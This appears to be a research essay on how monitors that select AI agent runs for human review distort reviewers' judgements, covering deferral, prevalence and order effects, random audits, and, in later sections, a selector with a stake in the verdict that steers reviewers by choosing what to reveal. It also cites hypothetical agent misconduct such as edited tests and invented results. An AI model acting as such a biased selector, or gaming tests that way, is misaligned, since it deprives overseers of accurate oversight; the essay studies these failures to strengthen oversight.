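A rule that defers uncertain cases to people will tend to over-select a class that was rare in training, because a model's predictions for that class are usually less certain. Pesenti and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays, of which only 3.21% belonged to the rarer class. They set three deferral rules to send people about 10% of the test images, and the rules sent 38%, 46% and 48% of the images in the rare class.

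Over-selecting a class doesn't necessarily make it the majority. If the rare class made up the same 3.21% of the test images, it would make up about 12% to 16% of the images people saw. That is four or five times its natural share, but still a minority.

A class makes up most of the deferred cases when it is rare in training but common in use. Pesenti and colleagues tested this by removing most examples of one class from the training data while leaving the test data unchanged. With galaxy images, that class grew from about half of the deferred cases to roughly 90% under two rules and 67% under the third. With hateful and offensive tweets, it reached about 90% under all three. A monitor that had seen few examples of a new kind of misconduct might fill the review queue with it in the same way, if the monitor was unsure about those runs rather than confidently wrong. Queues can also contain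 too many innocent cases, as when mismatched lie detectors in SOLiD flagged many honest answers.

### The galaxy experiment

For the second step, Pesenti and colleagues recruited people online and analysed results from 226 of them. Each person sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants were told that an AI model had preferred to leave these images to a human, but were given no hint about how many were smooth. The share of smooth galaxies was 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. All groups saw pictures from the same two pools, in random order, and nobody learned which answers were correct.

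People did worst on whichever class was in the majority. The figures below for non-smooth galaxies are approximate, and two were calculated from each group's overall accuracy.

| Share of this class in the pile | Smooth galaxies correct | Non-smooth galaxies correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | about 65% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% |
| 10% | 79% | about 86% |

Accuracy on the majority class was lower than in a balanced set, by 10 points for smooth galaxies and about 13 for non-smooth ones. Accuracy on the rare class was higher, although for smooth galaxies the rise could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group but 65% and 66% in the others, because most of their pictures belonged to the class on which accuracy fell.

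By the formulas above, people in the three groups were about equally good at telling the galaxies apart, but they differed in how readily they used each answer. They called about 57% of the galaxies smooth when 90% were, 47% when half were, and 39% when 10% were, so their answers stayed much closer to an even split than the actual mix of galaxies did.

The prevalence effect predicts the opposite, with more mistakes on the rare class, so Pesenti and colleagues favour the test-taker's effect. They suggest that people expected a more even mix and became suspicious of giving the same answer repeatedly. Accuracy did not change over the session, so fatigue and unfamiliarity with the task are unlikely explanations.

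In the lopsided groups, when people switched from one answer to the other, they were more likely to be wrong the longer the run of identical answers before the switch. The balanced group did not show this pattern.

This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pattern could appear even if people ignored runs. When most galaxies are smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ends it is usually to "non-smooth". That answer is usually wrong because so few galaxies are non-smooth. If people judged every picture on its own at the accuracy rates in the table, their switches would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and only 43% after a run of five. Pesenti and colleagues adjusted for differences between images, which should remove some of this artefact but perhaps not all. They describe the analysis as exploratory and inconclusive.

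Prevalence-induced concept change fits the results at least as well. Participants had no feedback, didn't know the true mix, and had to decide where smooth ended and structured began along a continuous range of shapes. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies may have started to see a faint bump as structure, without thinking about runs of answers at all. Telling some participants the true mix in advance could test this. It should remove the suspicion of long runs, though it might bring back the ordinary prevalence effect.

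This is the closest experiment to a model choosing what human reviewers see. A deferral rule picked the images, although the experimenters removed unclear ones and set the proportions themselves. The task took about ten minutes and needed no expertise. A company's reviewers would have more time per case, written rules and colleagues to consult, which might reduce the effect. But they would also face cases with less certain answers than the shape of a galaxy.

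### When the reviewer knows that the AI abstained

Everyone in the galaxy study was told that the model had deferred, so the study couldn't show whether that message alone affects people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have several at once. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one randomly chosen group saw the AI's predictions for all three causes. For the other group, the system hid the predictions most likely to be wrong and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

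The results below cover only the causes where the AI was usually wrong. A missed treatment is one the patient needed but didn't get.

| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to normal, but missed treatments stayed 11 points higher than without AI. Diagnoses followed a similar pattern. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it as a sign of no disease, or that the causes with a visible prediction came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice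 and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

The cases without AI always came first, so what looks like an effect of the AI could also be a drift in clinicians' decisions during the survey. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both groups, as they would if clinicians became more reluctant to treat as they went on. The survey took only about 20 minutes, which makes a large drift less likely, but a group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether drift caused the rise.

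Bondi and colleagues found the opposite in their wildlife study. People were more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred, as long as they didn't see its prediction. The AI in that study either gave its one prediction or withheld it, but the clinicians saw predictions for some causes and not for others, which may have made the causes without predictions seem less important. Similarly, a monitor's report that gives a high score for deception and no score for sabotage could make sabotage seem less important to a reviewer.

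### Mostly false alarms or mostly real problems

Suppose 20 of the 200 runs in a queue are bad and the other 180 are false alarms. If reviewers know that most alerts are false, because they hear the results of later investigations or have done the job for years, the main danger is the prevalence effect, in which they will want more evidence before failing a run and will miss some of the bad ones. If they are new and never learn which verdicts were right, they will more likely broaden their definition of misconduct, or grow uneasy about passing everything, and fail too many acceptable runs.

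Figures from other studies give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If misses rose as much as they did from the laboratory to the clinic in the mammography study, reviewers would miss about four more of the 20 bad runs than in a balanced queue. If reviewers instead behaved like the people sorting galaxies, they would wrongly fail about 18 to 23 more of the good runs and catch one or two more of the bad ones.

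Now suppose the selector is very accurate, so that 180 of the runs are bad and only 20 are innocent. Reviewers who know this will tend to fail innocent runs, just as people wrongly flagged bags when 98% of them contained a target. Reviewers who don't know it may pass about 18 to 23 more bad runs, if they err as the galaxy sorters did. They would also be more lenient because borderline misconduct looks minor beside so many worse cases.

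The same mechanisms can also make reviewers' standards depend on the order of cases. A queue sorted from worst to best may be balanced overall, but its first fifty runs are mostly bad and its last fifty mostly harmless. Reviewers might adjust to each stretch as they reach it, or carry the standard from the first stretch into the rest. In the blood cell study, novices who had become reluctant to call cells abnormal during the part with feedback stayed reluctant when abnormal cells became common again and the feedback stopped.

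## How early successes and errors shape trust in the system under review

People who review an AI system's outputs also form an opinion of the system. By evening, the software company's reviewers have passed or failed 200 runs and have probably decided how much they trust the coding agent. The company might use their opinion to decide how much supervision the agent needs. Trust can also affect later verdicts, because a reviewer who trusts the agent may read its next transcript less carefully. Psychologists call the extreme form of this *automation bias*, in which people assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

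A selector could influence trust by choosing when reviewers see the agent's mistakes. Showing the agent's good runs first will make it look better than it is if reviewers give more weight to early evidence (a *primacy effect*), and worse than it is if they give more weight to later evidence (a *recency effect*).

### How the same evidence can lead to different beliefs

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, can produce either effect. In the model, people take in evidence one piece at a time and adjust the belief they already hold:

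new belief = old belief + *w* × (*s* − *R*).

The belief is a number between 0 and 1, such as a reviewer's confidence that an agent is reliable. *s* is the value of the new evidence, and *R* is the point the reviewer compares it with. When people treat evidence as simply for or against a claim, *R* is 0 and *s* runs from −1 to +1. The weight *w* is α × old belief for bad news and β × (1 − old belief) for good news, where α and β are the person's sensitivity to each kind. Bad news therefore lowers trust most when trust is high, and good news raises it most when trust is low.

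Suppose a reviewer starts with 50% trust and sees two good runs (*s* = 0.4) and two bad ones (*s* = −0.4), with α and β both equal to 1. Each bad run removes 40% of the reviewer's current trust, and each good run closes 40% of the gap between current trust and 100%.

| | Good runs first | Bad runs first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After the first run | 70% | 30% |
| After the second | 82% | 18% |
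| After the third | 49% | 51% |
| After the fourth | 30% | 70% |

The reviewer ends at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, which is a strong recency effect. Multiplying the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence would give the same figure in both orders. If two runs each double the odds that the agent is reliable and two each halve them, the estimate returns to its starting point of 50% in any order.

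The model produces primacy if people become less sensitive to evidence as a series goes on. If the last two runs count a quarter as much, the reviewer ends at 66% when the good runs come first and at 34% when the bad runs do. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency when people update after each piece of a short, mixed series, and a shift towards primacy when the series is long. They also expected primacy when people judge a short series of simple evidence only at the end. A queue of 200 runs is long, but the reviewer gives a verdict on each one, so the model doesn't clearly predict either effect.

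### Strengths first or weaknesses first

The best-known evidence that first impressions shape trust comes from Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. They asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff had followed a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students had thirty cooking videos and an AI search tool that sorted the videos by whether it had detected a given action, object or location. Four rules depended on things the tool recognised well, and four on things it often got wrong. Half of the students started with the rules the tool handled well, and the rest started with the rules it handled badly.

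Students who saw the tool's strengths first got more of the rules wrong than students who saw its weaknesses first. The order explained about 6% of the variation in errors (partial eta squared = 0.058), a gap of about half a standard deviation. Students who saw the weaknesses first underrated the tool's accuracy on the things it recognised well, rating it about half a standard deviation lower than the other group did. The two groups' ratings of its weak points did not clearly differ.

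Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led to automation bias, based on the extra errors and the students' own reports of how much they had used the tool's explanations. They did not measure how often students accepted a wrong result, and both groups ran about the same number of searches per rule. Drift could also explain the errors. The rules that exposed the tool's weaknesses were presumably the easiest to get wrong, and one group reached them at the end of a 20-minute task, when some students may have been tired or in a hurry. The underrating of the tool's strengths is better evidence of a lasting first impression, because everyone gave those ratings after working through the same rules.

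Explanations did not remove the effect. Half of the students could see why the tool had matched a video to a search. This made them more confident that they could predict its behaviour, but their predictions were right about 60% of the time, the same as those of students without explanations.

First impressions may matter more for experts. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found that early errors lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system. Experts can presumably tell when an early output is wrong. The people who review agent transcripts are usually closer to experts, so studies of novices could understate how much first impressions affect them.

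### Trust across several rounds

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found no effect of order on trust. Its 153 participants checked the output of what they believed was an AI system for finding faces, in three rounds of 30 images. The researchers had actually placed all the boxes marking faces. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, fell from 90% to 80% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, so everyone saw 18 errors in 90 images.

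Participants noticed these changes. Those who saw accuracy rise said the system had improved, and those who saw it fall gave it much lower ratings for change. Yet the two groups' trust at the end, measured by agreement with statements such as "The system performs reliably", did not clearly differ. Participants may have judged the system on its whole record rather than on the trend, as they should have. But with only about 50 people on each schedule, a study would miss a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, and a difference of that size is not much smaller than the effects in the kitchen study.

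Having to correct errors had a clearer effect on trust. Half of the participants corrected wrong boxes, while the others only marked each image as right or wrong. Those who made corrections trusted the system less, by a little under half a standard deviation, and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it easier to remember. For the same reason, a reviewer who has to write a report on every failed run might become too pessimistic about the agent.

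A follow-up shows that opinions of a system can change even when the system doesn't. In Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, accuracy stayed at 80% in every round. People who checked face detection gave lower accuracy estimates in the third round than in the first, while people who checked whether a system had correctly sorted textbook passages into history and computer science thought it was getting better. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because a missed face is an obvious mistake, whereas the words that reveal a passage's topic are partly a matter of opinion. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. Whatever the reason, a company should not treat a change in its reviewers' trust as proof that the agent has changed.

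### The same errors, early or late

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of order by a team that included two of the galaxy experiment's researchers. It covered two experiments with 713 participants in total. They saw blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that an AI model had supposedly placed around it, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

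The first experiment used 40 photographs and had 359 participants. The model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. All three groups saw the same photographs with the same number of misplaced boxes, so the experiment tested only the effect of order. In the results below, participants' accuracy is the overlap between their final box and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and agreement is the overlap between their final box and the model's.

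| | Most errors early | Errors spread evenly | Most errors late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with misplaced boxes, easy images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Agreement with misplaced boxes, difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

Order made a clear difference only to agreement with misplaced boxes on difficult images. This agreement was 0.05 lower among people who had seen most of the errors early, a small primacy effect in absolute terms. Even someone who corrected every box perfectly would score about 0.125, because half of the misplaced boxes covered a quarter of the correct area. Early errors reduced the agreement above that baseline by roughly two-fifths.

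The effect came mainly from difficult images with partly wrong boxes, and only four of the 40 images were of this kind. In a pilot described in an earlier version of the paper (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), people scored 0.41 on such images and 0.83 on easy ones with partly wrong boxes. Order mattered most where the right answer was least clear, as it did for the asylum judges and baseball umpires.

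The evidence that error timing had little or no effect on trust is fairly convincing. The reported averages and spreads put the difference between the early-error and late-error groups between −0.33 and 0.19 points on the seven-point scale. The small effect on agreement is less certain, because Pesenti and colleagues used one fixed sequence for each group, and something particular to one sequence could have caused it. The early-error group also saw 12 of its 16 misplaced boxes in the first half, when people may have been more alert. But if alertness explained the whole effect, the group with evenly spread errors should have scored between the other two, and it scored the same as the late-error group.

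In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. The model's accuracy was 40%, 60% or 80% in the first session, depending on the group. The researchers then said that they were updating the model and showed everyone an identical second session at 60%. The first session left almost no trace:

| Second session | After 40% accuracy | After 60% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
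| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The groups saw different numbers of errors overall, so any difference between them would have been a selection effect under the definitions used for review queues. Participants were also told that the model had been updated, which gave them a good reason to ignore what they had seen before. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. That would reassure a company that announces every update to its reviewers, but the experiment can't show how people respond to unannounced updates.

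Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this way of correcting models. Their evidence supports that conclusion for quick corrections of visible errors.

### Three good or bad suggestions at the start

The largest test of first impressions, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), used a slower task. In it, 2,784 people each checked ten greenhouse gas figures, which an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, against the original tables. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. The remaining seven were the same for everyone and included four errors.

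The first three figures made no meaningful difference to accuracy on the other seven, to how many errors people missed, or to how many correct figures they rejected. A different change to the task raised accuracy from 66% to 68%, a statistically significant difference, so an effect of first impressions much larger than two percentage points would probably have shown up too. Three figures may be too few to form a lasting impression, although Beck and colleagues chose three because earlier research suggested it would be enough.

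The opinions people brought with them mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view missed more of the AI's errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so some other difference between the participants could explain the result. Still, a selector may be unable to shift a reviewer's general view of AI enough to affect their review, at least with a handful of cases.

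### From blurred faces to agent transcripts

Because of their six-second limit, the face experiments could overestimate or underestimate the effect of order in longer reviews. People under time pressure tend to rely more on first impressions and anchors, so if order had little effect in six seconds, it might have even less in the five minutes that the software company's reviewers have for each run.

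But trust has little effect on what reviewers see in the face task, because the whole image is visible at once. A reviewer with five minutes and a million-token transcript has to choose which parts to read. One who trusts the agent may read the closing summary, skip the tool calls, and miss evidence that would have changed the verdict. Order effects caused by skipped reading could therefore be larger for transcripts than any effect these experiments measured.

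The face task also took at most four minutes per session, so participants had little time to form a settled view of the system, whereas reviewers may work with the same agent for months. Anyone who finds the face can see that a box is misplaced, but reasonable people can disagree about the edited test. Order affected agreement only on images where the answer was hard to see, so it would probably have more effect in a queue full of ambiguous cases.

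The kitchen and emissions studies come closer to transcript review, because people had to look for evidence themselves. Their results conflict. The emissions study is about 25 times as large and experts established its correct answers, so it deserves more weight on whether a few early outputs change later verdicts. The kitchen study's stronger evidence is about how people rated the system afterwards, which the emissions study did not ask. Both could be right if early errors affect people's general opinion of a system but not most of their verdicts on single outputs.

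Reviewers of agent transcripts also form a view of the monitor that flags cases for them, which none of these experiments included. If a queue opens with the deleted database and other obvious misconduct, reviewers may come to trust the monitor and accept its weaker flags later, even as they lose trust in the agent. Both changes would make them more likely to mark the edited test as a fail.

### When the AI's answer comes before the evidence

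Order can also matter within a single case. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who judged an AI's answers to questions they could not easily answer themselves, which is the central problem of scalable oversight. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

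In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. On average, the probability they gave to the chatbot's preferred answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved towards that answer even when it was wrong, though by less. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than if they had accepted the chatbot's answer every time. Half of them had first read arguments for both answers. This did not clearly improve accuracy overall, but it did on questions where the chatbot was wrong. That comparison was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

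The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. They gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, estimated again, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a checklist written by GPT-4. The checklist did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Even after the research, both groups scored slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

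Research also made people more confident in the AI's answer when that answer was wrong, even in the group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, including claims that did not settle the question. Alternatively, on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the evidence easiest to find online may also have supported the wrong answer. Ten other people who did the research without any AI answer also reached 73%, but that group is too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

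Neither experiment varied the order of cases, so neither directly tested whether an agent's early errors affect trust in its later work. The second experiment is relevant to a narrower question about order within a case. All participants saw the AI's answer before doing the research, and the answer seems to have influenced how they interpreted the evidence. A comparison group that did the research first would show whether the sequence was responsible. Without that comparison, we can only infer that a reviewer who reads a monitor's findings before the transcript will tend to find support for them, even with time to check.

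## What selection does to a reviewer who reasons perfectly

A selector can mislead even a reviewer who never tires, remembers everything and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds held beforehand by the strength of each new piece of evidence. It can also leave such a reviewer unable to conclude anything. So even if a company trained its reviewers to overcome contrast, drift and first impressions, which are faults of human judgement, some problems would remain.

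### Why order alone does not matter

Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether a coding agent is unreliable. Let *L*₁ be the strength of the first run as evidence that it is, and so on up to *L*ₙ. Suppose also that the runs are independent: once the reviewer knows which kind of agent it is, one run gives no further clue about another. Then

odds after all *n* runs = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ.

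Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the order of review doesn't change the reviewer's final belief. Jacobs (2025) proves a more general version of this result in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*.

The proof covers only the final belief. Before that, the reviewer's beliefs differ with the review order, so a reviewer who has to give each verdict before opening the next run might approve a doubtful run early on and regret it after learning how unreliable the agent is. A perfect reasoner can fix this by revisiting the early verdicts.

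The proof also assumes that the order carries no information. If a monitor ranks the queue, a run's position shows how suspicious the monitor rated it, and a perfect reasoner would count that as evidence too.

### When time runs out

The reviewer must also read every run. Suppose the software company's selector flags 300 runs, 90 of them bad, and the reviewers have time for 200.

| Order of the queue | Bad runs among the 200 read | Bad runs among the 100 unread |
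|---|---|---|
| Worst first | 90 | 0 |
| Random | about 60 | about 30 |
| Best first | 0 | 90 |

The selector changed only the order, but the reviewers read different sets of runs as a result, so this is a selection effect. A selector can also reduce how many transcripts people read by putting the longest ones first.

A reviewer who knows that a queue of 300 runs is sorted perfectly from worst to best can conclude, after reading 90 bad runs and then 110 good ones, that the other 100 are good. If the queue is sorted from best to worst instead, a reviewer who has read 200 good runs knows almost nothing about the rest, because the bad ones could start at position 201. If this reviewer wrongly believes that the queue runs worst first, they will reason flawlessly from that belief to the conclusion that all 300 runs are good.

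### One pile, three answers

The same difficulty is much larger when the selector picks from everything an agent does. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million runs and a selector sends 1,000 of them to reviewers, a fraction similar to or larger than the share of traffic that OpenAI's monitor sent to people. The reviewers correctly find that 200 of the 1,000 are bad, but they still have to estimate how many of the 10 million are bad.

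| How the selector picked the 1,000 | Bad runs in all |
|---|---|
| By chance | 1.75 to 2.25 million (95% interval) |
| The worst 1,000, perfectly ranked | 200 |
| The best 1,000, perfectly ranked | 9,999,200 |

If the selector picked the worst runs and 800 of them were good, it must have picked every bad run, and if it picked the best runs and 200 of them were bad, it must have picked every good run. The reviewed runs are identical in all three cases.

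By itself, the pile sets no useful upper limit on the number of bad runs elsewhere. To learn anything about the unseen runs, a reviewer has to work out how likely this pile would be if there were 200 bad runs, 20,000, or 2 million. Those probabilities depend on how the selector picks, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule can't calculate them. Knowing roughly what the selector looks for isn't enough either, because a monitor that catches half of all bad runs would leave 200 unseen, while one that catches 1% would leave 19,800. The 20% failure rate measures how often the monitor's picks were right, not how many bad runs it missed.

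### What a random audit adds

A random audit can set such a limit, because the auditor knows the selection rule. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 of the remaining runs by chance, which at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and the reviewers find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the remaining runs were bad, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so at 95% confidence, up to 0.1% of the remaining runs, or about 10,000, could be bad. For any large number *n* of clean audits, the limit is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1,000 bad runs would take 30,000 clean audits. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure and might think they never would.

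The limit holds only if reviewers recognise every bad run they open. A reviewer who reasons perfectly can still miss one, because the transcript may not contain the evidence. If only half of the bad runs leave evidence in their transcripts, the limit doubles to about 20,000.

A Bayesian reviewer would also use what they knew before the audit, and that knowledge can matter more than the audit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, which had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. Winkler and colleagues get a limit of 0.11% from the same patients by starting from the old agent's record of 0.15% and treating a rate above 0.75% as unlikely.

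A developer with a good record from an earlier model could lower its own limit in this way, but most of the reassurance would then come from that record. The record is much less reassuring if the developer worries that the new model behaves differently and may be hiding it.

Using the upper limit isn't always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder is about 2% if we use the 3/*n* limit as the test's false-alarm rate, but about 5% if we use Winkler and colleagues' best estimate. Similarly, a developer that used the upper limit for its monitor's false-alarm rate would underestimate the chance that the monitor's first warning of a rare kind of sabotage was real.

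### Weighting each run by its chance of review

The developer can combine the selector's pile with the random audit if it knows the chance π that each run had of reaching a reviewer. The *inverse-probability estimator* adds up 1/π for every bad run that reviewers find:

estimated number of bad runs = sum of 1/π over the bad runs found.

Every run in the selector's top 1,000 was certain to reach a reviewer, so π is 1 and the 200 bad runs count as 200. The audit drew 3,000 of the other 9,999,000 runs, so each had a 1 in 3,333 chance of being drawn. If the audit had found two bad runs, each would count as 3,333, and the estimate would be 200 + 6,666 = 6,866. This works because a bad run with a 1 in 3,333 chance of being drawn counts 3,333 times when it is drawn, so on average it counts once.

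When the audit finds nothing, the estimate is 200, but there could still be 10,000 more bad runs. The developer should therefore report the upper limit next to the estimate.

Without an audit, the low-ranked runs have no chance of review. Bad runs among them never enter the sum, so the estimate stays at 200 whether there are none or nine million. Changing the weights can't fix this, because no low-ranked run is in the sample. Giving those runs a tiny chance of review does fix it, but makes the estimate vary widely. If the developer audited only ten of them, each would stand for about a million runs, and finding one bad run would raise the estimate from 200 to about a million.

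A suspicion score can't replace these probabilities. If the developer reviews only runs that score 60 or more out of 100, a run that scores 10 has zero chance of review, not a 10% chance.

### When the selector has a stake in the verdict

A selector might also favour a particular verdict, for example because it shares a model with the agent under review or because its training rewarded it when reviewers passed runs. Economists have studied a similar problem with salespeople and lawyers, and one of their results is surprisingly hopeful.

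In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them. Suppose a developer has tested its agent, and the buyer knows only that the score is 90, 60 or 30, each equally likely. If the buyer treated silence as an average score of 60, a developer with a 90 would publish it. Silence would then mean 60 or 30, an average of 45, so a developer with a 60 would publish too. After that, silence could only mean 30. Milgrom proves that a buyer who reasons this way, assuming the worst about anything missing, learns everything relevant to the purchase.

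Reviewers rarely have time to review everything, and Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. In one equilibrium of this version, the salesman shows the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that every hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. Suppose an agent has done ten runs, with quality scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a selector shows the best three, which scored 95, 92 and 88. A reviewer who treats them as typical would estimate the agent's average at about 92. A reviewer who knows the selection rule infers that the other seven scored between 0 and 88, or 44 on average, and estimates the agent's average at about 58.

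This kind of scepticism depends on conditions that AI oversight may not meet. The full-disclosure result assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back and knows which way he is biased, and that the salesman can't misreport. A reviewer may not know which logs exist or whether a monitor is biased at all, and the monitor's summary of a transcript can be wrong.

Innocent reasons for silence weaken the argument further. Suppose that half the time the developer in the example has no test result to publish. A developer with a score of 30 can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result, and a perfectly rational customer will value silence at 52.5. Similarly, a missing report on an agent's run could mean that the monitor found something and didn't report it, or that the monitor didn't cover the run.

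Adding a rival selector may be unnecessary or insufficient, depending on what the reviewer knows. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that competition between parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. Without this knowledge, competition is not generally enough, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The interests of two monitors built on similar models might not be opposed at all.

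### Persuading a reviewer who knows the rule

A reviewer who knows exactly how the selector works and never receives a false report may still reach the verdicts the selector favours. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge would acquit everyone.

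The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must by law report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows all this, calculates that an incriminated defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely). The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

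A reviewer may face the opposite danger. Suppose 70 of 100 suspicious runs are bad, and the selector favours passes. It chooses a check that clears all 30 good runs and 30 of the bad ones. The reviewer passes those 60 runs, half of which are bad. Without the check, the reviewer would have failed all 100 runs, including the 30 good ones. The reviewer makes 30 mistakes either way, but with the check the mistakes are bad runs that got through. Knowing the selector's rule keeps the reviewer from making more mistakes, but it doesn't stop the selector from choosing which mistakes they make.

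Under a stricter standard, the selector can get far fewer bad runs passed. If passing a bad run is ten times as harmful as failing a good one, the reviewer should pass a run only when the chance that it is bad is at most 1 in 11. The selector can then get only 3 bad runs passed along with the 30 good ones, rather than 30 bad runs.

Asking the reviewer for probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts might help too. Under Bayes' rule, the reviewer's average belief equals the starting figure whatever the selector reveals. In the example, 60 runs at 50% and 40 at 100% average 70%. The selector gains only because a pass-or-fail verdict flips at a threshold. If the developer judged the agent by the reviewer's average probability, the choice of check would not affect the result.

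Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation, that the prosecutor can't suppress the result, and that both start from the same correct beliefs. A reviewer of AI outputs may have none of these protections. The selection rule may sit inside a neural network that nobody can fully describe, later filters may discard results, and nobody may know how common misconduct is. Without these protections, the reviewer can do worse than with no information. If the selector cleared all 100 runs and the reviewer wrongly believed its check was accurate, the reviewer would pass all 70 bad ones.

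### Verdicts that train the next selector

A selector with no stake in the outcome can also go wrong if it learns from the verdicts on cases it selected. Suppose the software company's monitor gives high scores to runs with edited tests and low scores to runs with invented experimental results. Reviewers open the runs with edited tests and fail many of them, which gives the monitor more examples of bad test edits. Nobody opens the runs with invented results, so when the company retrains the monitor on the verdicts, it learns nothing about them and gives them low scores again.

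Lykouris and Weng (2024) analyse this loop in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, which studies social media, where posts vastly outnumber reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. In their model, an algorithm decides whether to keep each new post, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post people review next. Reviewers are always right, but the algorithm gets labels only for the posts they review.

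One example has two types of post, text and video. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the algorithm starts with no data on videos. Text posts stay online 96 times as long, so a mistake about a text post does more damage. The algorithm queues posts according to how much harm a review could prevent, using the highest plausible estimate when it is unsure, and people review the type with the longer queue. The text queue is already long when videos start to arrive, and it stays longer than the video queue, so almost certainly no reviewer ever sees a video. With no evidence that videos are harmful, the algorithm keeps them all.

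Each step in this example is sensible in the short term, since reviewing a text post does prevent more harm that day. However, the algorithm doesn't account for how a label could improve later decisions. One reviewed video would provide little evidence, but a few dozen would show that the platform should remove videos by default.

Lykouris and Weng solve this with a second queue. When the algorithm has too few labels to classify a type of post as harmful or harmless on average, it puts one post of that type in the second queue, and reviewers take that post first. The queue never holds more than one post, and a type stops qualifying once it has enough labels, so the queue takes up little of the reviewers' time. Lykouris and Weng prove that the resulting losses are close to the lowest that any method could achieve over a long enough period.

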